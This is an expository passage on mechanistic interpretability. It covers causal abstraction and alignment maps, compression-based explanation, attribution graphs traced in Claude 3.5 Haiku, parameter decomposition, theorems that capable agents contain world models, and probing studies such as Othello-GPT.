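Linear maps rule out the lookup tables in the proof, and there is some evidence that they suit language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, but a circle can fit in a two-dimensional subspace, which a rotation can isolate. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. Researchers have also searched mostly with linear tools, so their failure to find non-linear representations in language models is weaker evidence that none exist.

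Even a rotation can find a match that has little to do with how a network normally works. Here is another invented network, in which f is a feature of the input that is either 0 or 1:

```
r = f       carries the feature and affects the output
d = f       carries the feature but has no effect on the output
e = 0       is always 0, but would affect the output if it changed
output = r + 2e       (above 0.5 means true)
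```

In ordinary runs, only r carries the feature to the output. But suppose we swap the coordinate along the direction halfway between d and e. If f is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, the swap sets both d and e to 0.5. The output becomes 0 + 1 = 1, which correctly means "true". If f is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, e becomes −0.5 and the output is 1 − 1 = 0, which is also correct. The subspace gets a perfect score without containing r, because the swap activates a path through e that the network never uses.

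Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that subspace swaps can produce such "interpretability illusions", in which the behaviour changes through a parallel pathway. According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions might result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality. The swapped coordinate in the example varies with the feature, and changing it changes the output, so it would count as a cause under some definitions. Atticus Geiger was an author of both the 2024 paper and the reply.

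Swapping d and e separately exposes the problem in this example, since neither swap has any effect. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which directions are normally inactive. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a linear map combines causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This risk was greater for maps that combined a rotation with a more flexible linear step. But rotations alone failed on tasks that required more flexibility, so restricting the map further is not always better.

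### Random networks, new names and separate mechanisms

Comparing the trained network with a randomly initialised one can show whether a match depends on anything the network learned. In the Pythia experiments, the complex maps failed this check because they scored 100% on random models. Rotations did better, approaching a perfect score only after training. The Alpaca study used random rotations for a different check, which kept the trained network and randomised the map.

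A trained network that beats a random one has learned something relevant, but it may still use a different algorithm from the one being tested. For instance, both algorithms for "exclusive or" might beat a random network.

Testing the map on new inputs can reveal more if they differ enough from the training inputs. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the team tested with entirely different names, even the complex maps failed on the random model with 410 million parameters. On the fully trained model, the complex map still scored 100%, and the rotation scored reasonably high.

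This result makes sense if the map for the random model had learned something like a table of names, which would be useless for names it wasn't trained on. It is also the best evidence in these experiments that the trained model contains a variable the random model lacks, though it comes from one task and one model. The test would still miss some false matches. For example, the subspace between d and e would pass on any new input, because d always follows the feature.

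We could also require the network to match the algorithm step by step, as in mechanism-level abstraction. This catches some errors that a test of final answers would miss, such as those of the network that rounded its sums. But it does not help if the map is unrestricted. The network that copies p and q still passes, because we can count the map as part of each step. The first step copies the inputs and applies the map, which gives the right v. The second undoes the map and reads h1, which gives the right output. To reject the roundabout algorithm, we also have to restrict the map, for example by requiring v to have its own neuron. Even with variables assigned to neurons, the 25 readings of the "exclusive or" circuits fitted every gate exactly.

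### Charging for complexity

Researchers could penalise complex maps instead of banning them. They have had a similar debate about probes, small classifiers that read a concept off a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to work out the concept itself, even if the network never does. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, while others compared its accuracy with its complexity or with its description length, the number of bits needed to state it. Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate was never settled.

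Their results suggest that the complexity of a map measures something real. For the largest Pythia model, a near-perfect match required a complex map early in training, but a single-layer map was enough later. We would still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer, because the experiments don't establish that.

Researchers can also limit how much a map magnifies small differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist between the same two causal models. It compares representations using only linear maps that never make a vector longer. A limit of this kind would rule out some of the more contrived matches. In the network trained on the puzzle about pairs, for example, two inputs with the same answer could have activations less than a thousandth apart. A map would have to magnify that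 gap greatly to give them clearly different codes.

Penalizing complexity only in the map could encourage researchers to move it into the algorithm. In the extreme case, they could use the whole network as its own algorithm, which would need no translation but explain nothing. Penalizing the total complexity of the algorithm and the map avoids this. For the network that outputs p, the simplest algorithm copies p, and its variable corresponds directly to h1. The roundabout algorithm needs two comparisons and its map needs two more, so both are more complex.

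## Finding a network's parts by compression

A penalty on total complexity helps researchers choose between algorithms they have already thought of, and it might also help them find new ones. They would start from the network, redraw it as a simpler diagram that computes the same function, and keep simplifying it until the parts are simple enough to describe. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) sets out a framework for this search, building on the compositional models of Tull and colleagues. Gauderis and colleagues hope that compression will supply candidate algorithms for distributed alignment search to test.

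### Two explanations that have to agree

In the slippery-ground model, nothing stopped someone from writing "average rainfall" on a box that actually output humidity. Gauderis and colleagues add a condition that forbids this. There are two ways to explain a part of a model. One goes straight from the part's place in the diagram to a human concept. The other looks at what the part computes and describes that behaviour in human terms. Both must give the same explanation:

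```
explanation of the part  =  description of what the part computes
          I_S            =  I_C ∘ [[ · ]]
```

For the mislabelled box, the left side is "average rainfall" and the right side is "humidity", so the condition does not allow the label. The condition also guards against explanations based on behaviour alone. The two networks in the opening section both add three numbers and behave identically, but their parts compute different things. In a summary for computational creativity researchers, Gauderis and colleagues describe the aim as ruling out "just-so stories". Somebody still has to find out what each box computes, for example by comparing its output with rainfall records.

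Agreement alone is a weak requirement, because one could truthfully describe every box as "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore require each box's explanation to be detailed enough that someone could reconstruct the box's behaviour from it, to within a chosen tolerance. Researchers can check this on ordinary inputs only, or also under interventions. Joining the reconstructions gives the behaviour of the whole model if every one is exact, but small errors in the parts can produce a large error in the output.

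### Counting the bits

Many explanations could satisfy these conditions, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest, following the minimum description length principle from statistics. Suppose someone wants to send a list of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1 except in three places. Sending every digit takes 1,000 bits. Sending the rule "alternate" and the positions of the three exceptions takes fewer, since each position takes about 10 bits. Under the principle, the best rule is the one that takes the fewest bits to send together with its corrections.

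For a neural network, the list is the network's behaviour, the rule is the explanation, and the corrections measure how unfaithful the explanation is. Researchers can compute exactly what a network does, so they don't have to guess how much of the data is noise, as a statistician does. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on the error first, then look for the shortest explanation within it.

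Nobody can directly count the bits an explanation takes up in a person's head. Gauderis and colleagues use a substitute, the compositional description length:

```
L(M, I_S)  =  L(D)  +  Σ L([[f]])  +  L(I_C)

L(D)          the diagram: its boxes and how the wires join them
Σ L([[f]])    the contents of each different box, such as its weights
L(I_C)        the translation of those contents into human concepts
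```

The representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the contents of its boxes. A computer can calculate it once someone has chosen a code. The interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed for the translation, and this number depends on what the reader already knows. The formula counts the contents of each different box only once, so it favours diagrams that reuse their parts. A DisCoCirc diagram could use the "follows" box a hundred times, and the formula would count its weights only once.

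Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is never smaller than the length of the shortest statement of the explanation, because anyone who has the diagram, the contents and the translation can work out the explanation. But the shortest statement may be much shorter than the total, so reducing the total does not always shorten the explanation itself.

A refinement redraws the model as a different diagram of parts and keeps the function it computes. Gauderis and colleagues call it compressive if the representation complexity doesn't rise. They then ask when such a refinement improves the total, and their answer is the parsimony criterion:

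```
bits saved on the diagram and contents  ≥  extra bits needed for the translation
```

If a new diagram saves 500 bits but its boxes take 700 more bits to explain, the old diagram is better. This could happen if the new boxes represented concepts in a complicated non-linear way and the old ones represented them linearly. This criterion follows from the formula by subtraction, but to use it, researchers need a way to estimate how many bits it takes to explain the boxes.

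### Cutting a wire in a small classifier

Gauderis and colleagues work through one example, a classifier that takes 64 numbers and decides which of two animals and which of two colours it has been shown. Every box multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. The code charges 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. In the diagram, the numbers show how many values each wire carries:

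```
      animal             colour
         |                  |
        [g]                [h]
         |                /   \
         4         4 (cut)     32
          \         /          |
           \       /           |
             [f]               |
            /   \              |
           8     24            |
```

Box f turns the first 32 inputs into four numbers, which box g uses to choose the animal. Box h chooses the colour from the other 32 inputs. It also receives the four numbers from f and has weights for them, but after training they contribute nothing to its answer, so cutting the wire from f to h leaves the output unchanged. The diagram alone suggests that whatever affects the animal may affect the colour too.

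| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box for everything | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| Three boxes, with the wire from f to h | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
| Three boxes, without that wire | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

Cutting the wire saves 16 bits for the wire and 64 bits for its eight weights. It also leaves no path from the first 32 inputs to the colour, so we can argue that those inputs have no influence on it.

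Multiplying the consecutive matrices f and g into one would compress the classifier further, replacing two boxes that have 136 weights between them with a single box that has 64. Under the same code, the classifier would then take only 1,136 bits. The new diagram would give the same output but omit the four numbers that the network computes on the way to the animal. The strict definition of a refinement excludes it, because every original part must still correspond to something in the new diagram. Gauderis and colleagues also allow a looser version, which compares only the outputs of the whole model and so permits the merger.

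### A ladder of methods

Gauderis and colleagues use this difference to sort existing methods into levels by how closely the new diagram must follow the original network. One level consists of transcoders, which are wide networks trained to imitate a single layer while using only a few of their units at a time.

| Method | What has to match | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Nothing inside the network | Whether two networks reach the same answers by different steps |
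| Studies of attention heads | The parts are the network's own units | Mechanisms that span several units or occupy part of one |
| Transcoders | Each new part must match the layer it replaces | Patterns that span several layers |
| Attribution graphs | Only the output of the whole | Where in the original network a step happens, unless researchers make a further assumption |
| Weight-sparse transformers | No existing network | How any existing network works |

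Saliency maps could not distinguish the two networks that add three numbers, because each input affects the sum equally in both. Further down the table, researchers have more freedom to find natural parts, but it is harder to say what those parts correspond to in the original network.

### Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic have drawn attribution graphs for a commercial language model. An attribution graph is a causal graph of how a model arrived at one piece of its output for one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It works as follows:

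1. Train a simplified stand-in for the model's layers of neurons. For Haiku, it has 30 million units called features, of which about 235 are active at each word or word fragment. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training rewards the stand-in for reproducing the original layers' outputs and penalises it for using many features.
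2. Run the original model on the prompt and record where the stand-in goes wrong. Add these differences to the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, as they were in this run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up.
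4. Remove the parts with little influence and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

The graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, but only because the researchers added error nodes to supply whatever the stand-in missed. Without these nodes, the stand-in is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The stand-in predicted the same next word or fragment as the model on half of these prompts. In one of their example graphs, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes.

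In one example, Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". It also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" represents a step in the model's computation, not a causal relation between the city and the state. Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

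This is much like an interchange intervention, except that nobody had to write down a causal model with a variable for the state. That helps more when the algorithm is hard to guess. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5. Haiku combines "about 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

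On this account, Haiku never carries a one. Other models may add in a similar way, which could explain why the methods on the *MIB* benchmark had little success finding a carry in them, though the Haiku graph doesn't show how Llama or Gemma adds.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They think a faithful description would require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

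Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the stand-in responds to interventions as the original does, by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the stand-in's effects became very inaccurate. Larger stand-ins did worse on this test, although they were better at reproducing ordinary activations. A stand-in that imitates the model well on ordinary runs may therefore work quite differently inside, so good imitation is poor evidence that it works in the same way.

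Trying to keep graphs short can contribute to this. If a model strengthens the same signal in layer after layer, a single feature that writes to many layers can replace the whole chain. In one comparison, such features shortened the average path between prompt and answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a stand-in built layer by layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the shorter graph didn't show. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph has the wrong causal structure.

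The original graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain attention in terms of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a way to trace attention from a single run without building a stand-in. Anthropic made the code for the original method public in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so outside researchers can try it on open models. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

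### Splitting the weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, because activations change with the input. The weights stay the same, so a description of them could in principle hold for all inputs. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components and looks for the few that matter on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach and derived its training objective from minimum description length, so that the components used on any input should take as few bits as possible to describe. One setting controls how finely the method divides the network, and when it is zero, all the components merge back into the original network.

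According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any input, and each should be as simple as possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed a version that they could apply to a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

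The method splits each weight matrix into parts that each do one simple thing. A part measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction and writes a corresponding amount in another direction. For example, a part could read the sum of two neurons and add it to a third. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can handle networks that pack many mechanisms into the same neurons. A separate network predicts which parts are needed at each position in the text. The method then removes unneeded parts, wholly or partly, and trains the decomposition to keep the output the same.

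Bushnaq and colleagues require that the network's output stay intact when any combination of the unneeded components is removed. If they only tested removing all of them together, a method could pass by inventing a separate component for every training text, designed to produce the right output for that text alone. Such components would amount to a lookup table, like the alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, and would show nothing about how the network works. They fail the stricter test because any unneeded ones left in add their own outputs and spoil the answer. The team can't test every combination, so they try random ones and also use an adversary that searches for the most damaging.

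### What the parts of the weights do

The finished decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the limit on the number of parts up to eightfold, the number used hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used all the capacity available, mostly by dividing broad features into narrower ones. This is some evidence that the number of parts reflects the network and not just the researchers' settings.

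A study of single attention heads would miss what some of the parts do. Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous word. In this model, one pair of parts produces that behaviour in several heads, and removing its contribution greatly weakens attention to recent words in all of them. Gauderis and colleagues give this reason, in a table, for not taking the architecture's own units as the parts.

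The decomposition is far from exact. With all the parts in use, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the parts marked as needed, it did about as well as the original had after 8–12%. The decomposition held up moderately well when the adversary searched for 20 steps, but when the search ran for 320 steps, a standard measure of the change in the model's predictions rose from 0.8 to 40. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts drastically changes the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think some weakness is acceptable, because an adversary can exploit faint interactions that rarely matter, but they can't say how much is acceptable.

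They also edited the model by hand. One part was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon, so they changed that part's output to make the model produce the letter "o". This worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A conventional retraining method did better on the surrounding text with only 10 examples, and better everywhere with 947. Because they chose a task that suited them, the edit shows that a label can be good enough to act on, but not that most are.

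Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their attribution graphs, like Anthropic's, show how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them. Nobody can therefore compute the model's answer from the graph alone. A structural causal model, by contrast, includes an equation for every arrow.

### Whether shorter means easier to understand

A zip file is shorter than the text it contains, but nobody can read it. In Gauderis and colleagues' formula, the contents of such a file would be short and the translation long. They therefore need a reason to expect that compressing a network will not produce something equally unreadable.

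Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code satisfies a condition they call comonotonic coding, under which a model with a shorter representation is never harder to interpret. Every compressive refinement then meets the parsimony criterion, because the translation can't become more complex. But the condition assumes the link between shortness and understanding that needs to be established. They suggest codes that favour few connections, few dimensions and a hierarchical structure. It would take experiments to show whether such codes rank diagrams as people would, and they report none, on people or on a large model. Their animal-and-colour example uses a code they describe as naive, which doesn't satisfy the condition. They argue separately that cutting the wire makes nothing harder to interpret, which seems right in that case.

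The choice of code also affects which diagram is shortest. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits charged for each part matters less than the direction of the comparison, and cutting the wire does save bits however many a wire takes. But if each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the single-box diagram would take 2,288 bits and the diagram without the wire 2,320, making the single box the shortest of their three diagrams. It would also explain the least, like the bank's network drawn as one box labelled "credit decision".

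Gauderis and colleagues are optimistic because of a conjecture that one of them, Kola Ayonrinde, had put forward with a co-author. It says that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, as long as the knowledge implicit in the system stays within some limit of complexity. The idea is that a model does well at a task by exploiting regularities, and people often have concepts for the same regularities. The conjecture informs the choice of code, but the theorems don't depend on it. Gauderis and colleagues argue that if it is false for some model, researchers will notice because they won't find a successful compression. That would follow only if researchers could search thoroughly, since in practice a search may fail just because the method was poor.

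They also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. This makes it reasonable to look for a diagram of small parts. But logic gates are also small functions with few inputs, and a diagram that broke a language model down into billions of logic gates would be no easier to follow than the model's weights.

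The experiments give the conjecture some support. Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 differs from the one schools teach, but a person can follow it. Gao and colleagues found readable circuits after forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model sets of texts and asked it to find the one text in each set that didn't activate the same part as the others. The parts they found did about as well on this test as features from transcoders trained layer by layer, once the team ignored weak activity. The test shows that a part responds to a recognisable kind of text, but not that anyone understands what the part then does.

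Which description researchers shorten also matters. A transcoder with millions of features can describe each input with very few of them, but the full list of features is enormous, and adding a feature to shorten one input's description makes that list longer. Parameter decomposition counts the weights used on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a proxy, because people want to understand the computation, and two sets of weights of equal length may carry out computations of very different difficulty. They know of no principled general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Gauderis and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own framework, since standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. They suggest using a measure designed for readers with limited resources.

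Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter doesn't show whether the other three quarters of prompts could be explained. Haiku may answer them using mechanisms that people could understand but that the stand-in failed to capture, for example because they depend on attention. Or it may combine so many small influences that no short description would be faithful. To tell these apart, researchers would need a stand-in accurate enough to rule out its own errors as the cause of the failures.

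## Whether training puts the world's causal structure into a network

A faithful diagram of how a network computes may contain nothing about how the world works, as with the bank's loan model. Whether training also gives a network a causal model of its subject depends on what the training rewards. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems showing that a sufficiently capable agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, must have learned a model of its environment. Experiments on trained networks have given mixed results.

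Many researchers call a network's learned representation of the world's causal structure a world model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous. People also use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and one can even view a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world. A network might only track the world's current state, or it might also predict the effects of actions or represent which variables affect which.

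### Recovering a causal model from a doctor's choices

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions after a wide range of changes to that environment. The paper measures decisions by their regret, which is how far the expected payoff falls short of the best possible one. The changes are interventions, such as forcing a variable to a value or adding a constant to it, and the agent is told which one has taken place. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because an agent that makes good decisions without this information could also make them with it.

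The proof is a procedure for working out the causal model from the agent's choices. One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to give a pain relief drug to patients who may have two diseases, X and Y, that nobody can observe directly. Here is a version with invented numbers. The drug is worth 3 points to a patient with Y and −1 to a patient without it, because of side effects. Withholding it is worth 0. A researcher who wants to know whether X causes Y proceeds as follows:

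1. Tell the doctor that a treatment has cured everyone of X. She gives the drug.
2. Tell her that treatments have cured everyone of both diseases. She withholds the drug, because it would only do harm.
3. Tell her that a share q of the patients are as in step 1 and the rest are as in step 2, and that she can't tell them apart. Vary q to find the point at which she switches.

At that point the drug's average value is zero. If p is the share of patients who have Y after the cure for X, then:

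```
q × (3p − (1 − p))  −  (1 − q)  =  0,     so     p = 1 / (4q)
```

The researcher repeats this with X given to everyone (as a question to the doctor, not as an experiment on patients) and with X left alone:

| Change to X | The doctor switches at | Share of patients with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is cured of X | q = 1/2 | 50% |
| Everyone is given X | q = 1/3 | 75% |
| No change | q = 5/12 | 60% |

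Forcing X changes how common Y is, so X is a cause of Y. The last row shows that 40% of patients have X, because that rate would produce the 60%. The researcher now has the whole causal model of the two diseases, although the doctor only made yes-or-no decisions about a drug. In larger problems, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works back through their causes.

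Suppose the doctor's decisions can leave patients up to 0.1 points worse off on average than the best decisions would. She may then switch a little early or late, so a switch at 1/2 shows only that 45–55% of patients have Y, and a switch at 1/3 shows that 67.5–82.5% do. These ranges don't overlap, so X must still be a cause of Y. If her decisions can leave patients up to 0.3 points worse off, the ranges become 35–65% and 52.5–97.5%. These overlap, so the researcher can no longer be sure that X causes Y. In general, Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may omit weak causal links, but it never includes false ones.

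They tried the procedure on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. When the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference between its two options, they still recovered the correct graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated these agents by calculating the best decision and adding the permitted mistakes, so the test shows that the procedure tolerates imperfect agents but not that training produces agents this robust.

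The theorem's conditions are strict. The agent's regret must stay low after every such intervention on every variable that matters, including variables it can't observe. The researcher has to know the payoffs and the list of variables, which must include all common causes. The agent's decision must not affect these variables, which rules out tasks like steering a robot but allows diagnosis and classification. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to the excluded tasks. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, because otherwise the agent could always do the same thing and wouldn't need to learn anything. The theorem also excludes rare coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely the payoffs vary but not their average.

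### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that pursues many different goals in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 10%, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

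The researcher recovers a probability by making the agent choose between two goals. For example, a robot might push a stiff door that opens on 30% of attempts. It will push the door 10 times, and it must commit either to the goal that the door opens at most r times or to the goal that it opens more than r times. The chance of at most 2 openings is 38%, and the chance of at most 3 is 65%, so a robot that chooses well will pick "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. The researcher can infer from this switch that the door opens about 3 times in 10.

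More attempts give a more precise estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that for an action that leads to a given state with probability P, and an agent that can handle goals up to depth n, the error is limited as follows:

```
error  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For the door, an agent with a failure rate of 10% has an error of at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it has a nontrivial chance of achieving deep enough goals. The bound is less informative about rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 attempts, the error at a depth of 101 could be almost five times the probability of its opening.

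Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They tested a simplified procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got deeper, in the way the formula predicts. The proof covers only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable ones.

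### What the recovered models can answer

The models recovered in these ways can be used to answer associational and interventional questions, but not counterfactual ones. Richens and Everitt recover the causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes, which is enough to predict the effect of any intervention on the variables that matter to the payoff. Richens and colleagues recover only what is likely to follow from each of the agent's own actions. Their model usually doesn't show which of two variables affects the other within a single time step. They conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one.

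Answering counterfactual questions requires the functions themselves, but the doctor's decisions depend only on the probability of Y, which is 75% for patients with X and 50% for patients without it. If everyone who would get Y without X would also get it with X, two thirds of the patients with both diseases would have had Y without X. If X also protects some people from Y, the share could be as low as one third, but the doctor should make the same decisions in either case.

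The theorems also don't show where in a network the model is, or whether the network uses it. In the doctor's case, the researcher did the algebra. The agent could in principle be an enormous table of choices with no separate part for the link between X and Y. A similar problem arises when an alignment map does the computing itself. But researchers fit an alignment map to a particular network, whereas Richens and colleagues apply the same fixed procedure to every agent and use only the agent's choices as input, so the procedure can't supply facts about the environment that those choices don't contain. It still gives an interpretability researcher no diagram of the network, and Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it.

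Lorenz and Tull cite both theorems, along with a third paper, for the claim that embodied AI relies on accurate world models with causal structure "at the right level of abstraction". The two theorems support only part of this claim. They take the variables or states as given, so they don't show that an agent has found the right ones. They also show only that an agent has learned the model if it is this capable, so researchers have to examine trained networks to find out what ordinary training produces.

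### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any lines of opposing discs that it traps. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network might succeed either by exploiting superficial statistics of the move lists or by keeping track of the board.

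Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Non-linear probes were right 88–98% of the time, but linear ones only 76–79%. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this left open whether the network or the probe had computed the board state. Li and colleagues also changed the activations to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Richens and Everitt add that this worked even for boards outside the training data.

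Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes could read the board after all if they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. Getting from "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and combining the two is an "exclusive or", which a linear probe can't compute. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board along these linear directions, with the same effect on the moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The network also represents which discs each move flips, so it captures some of the game's dynamics as well as its current state.

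In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

A high probe score can still mislead, because who played on a square is often enough to guess its current owner without tracking flips. The reassessment *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) therefore compares the probes with predictions from a board on which no disc is ever flipped. Only accuracy above that level is evidence that the network computes flips. The reassessment used Li and colleagues' original network, which predicted a legal move in 99.94% of 58,992 positions, and concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

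Richens and colleagues warn that using edits to prove a network has a world model may be circular, because expecting sensible behaviour after an edit already assumes a causal model. The objection is weaker here because Li and colleagues observed that the moves changed correctly and didn't have to assume it.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but in other settings a predictor can often only assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examines small transformers trained on the output of Mess3, an artificial process that has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state, for example 60%, 30% and 10%, and revise these numbers after every symbol. Since they always add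 up to 100%, we can plot them as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences of symbols form a fractal, which researchers can calculate without looking at any network.

A linear map from the activations at the end of the network to the triangle produced nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the match was closer when the network's predictions were better. The linear map alone is therefore unlikely to have created the pattern, because the pattern would then also have appeared in the untrained network.

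The network's attention adds up contributions from earlier symbols, with less weight for more distant ones, instead of revising the probabilities one symbol at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the fractal halfway through the computation is clearly different from that of the ideal beliefs, which only the final layer's output matches. A researcher who compared only the final layer with an ideal predictor would therefore get the steps wrong. The beliefs are also purely associational, since nothing in the training data shows what would happen if someone changed the hidden state.

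### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a physical law in a transformer. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which made very accurate predictions possible. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them, and his law also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

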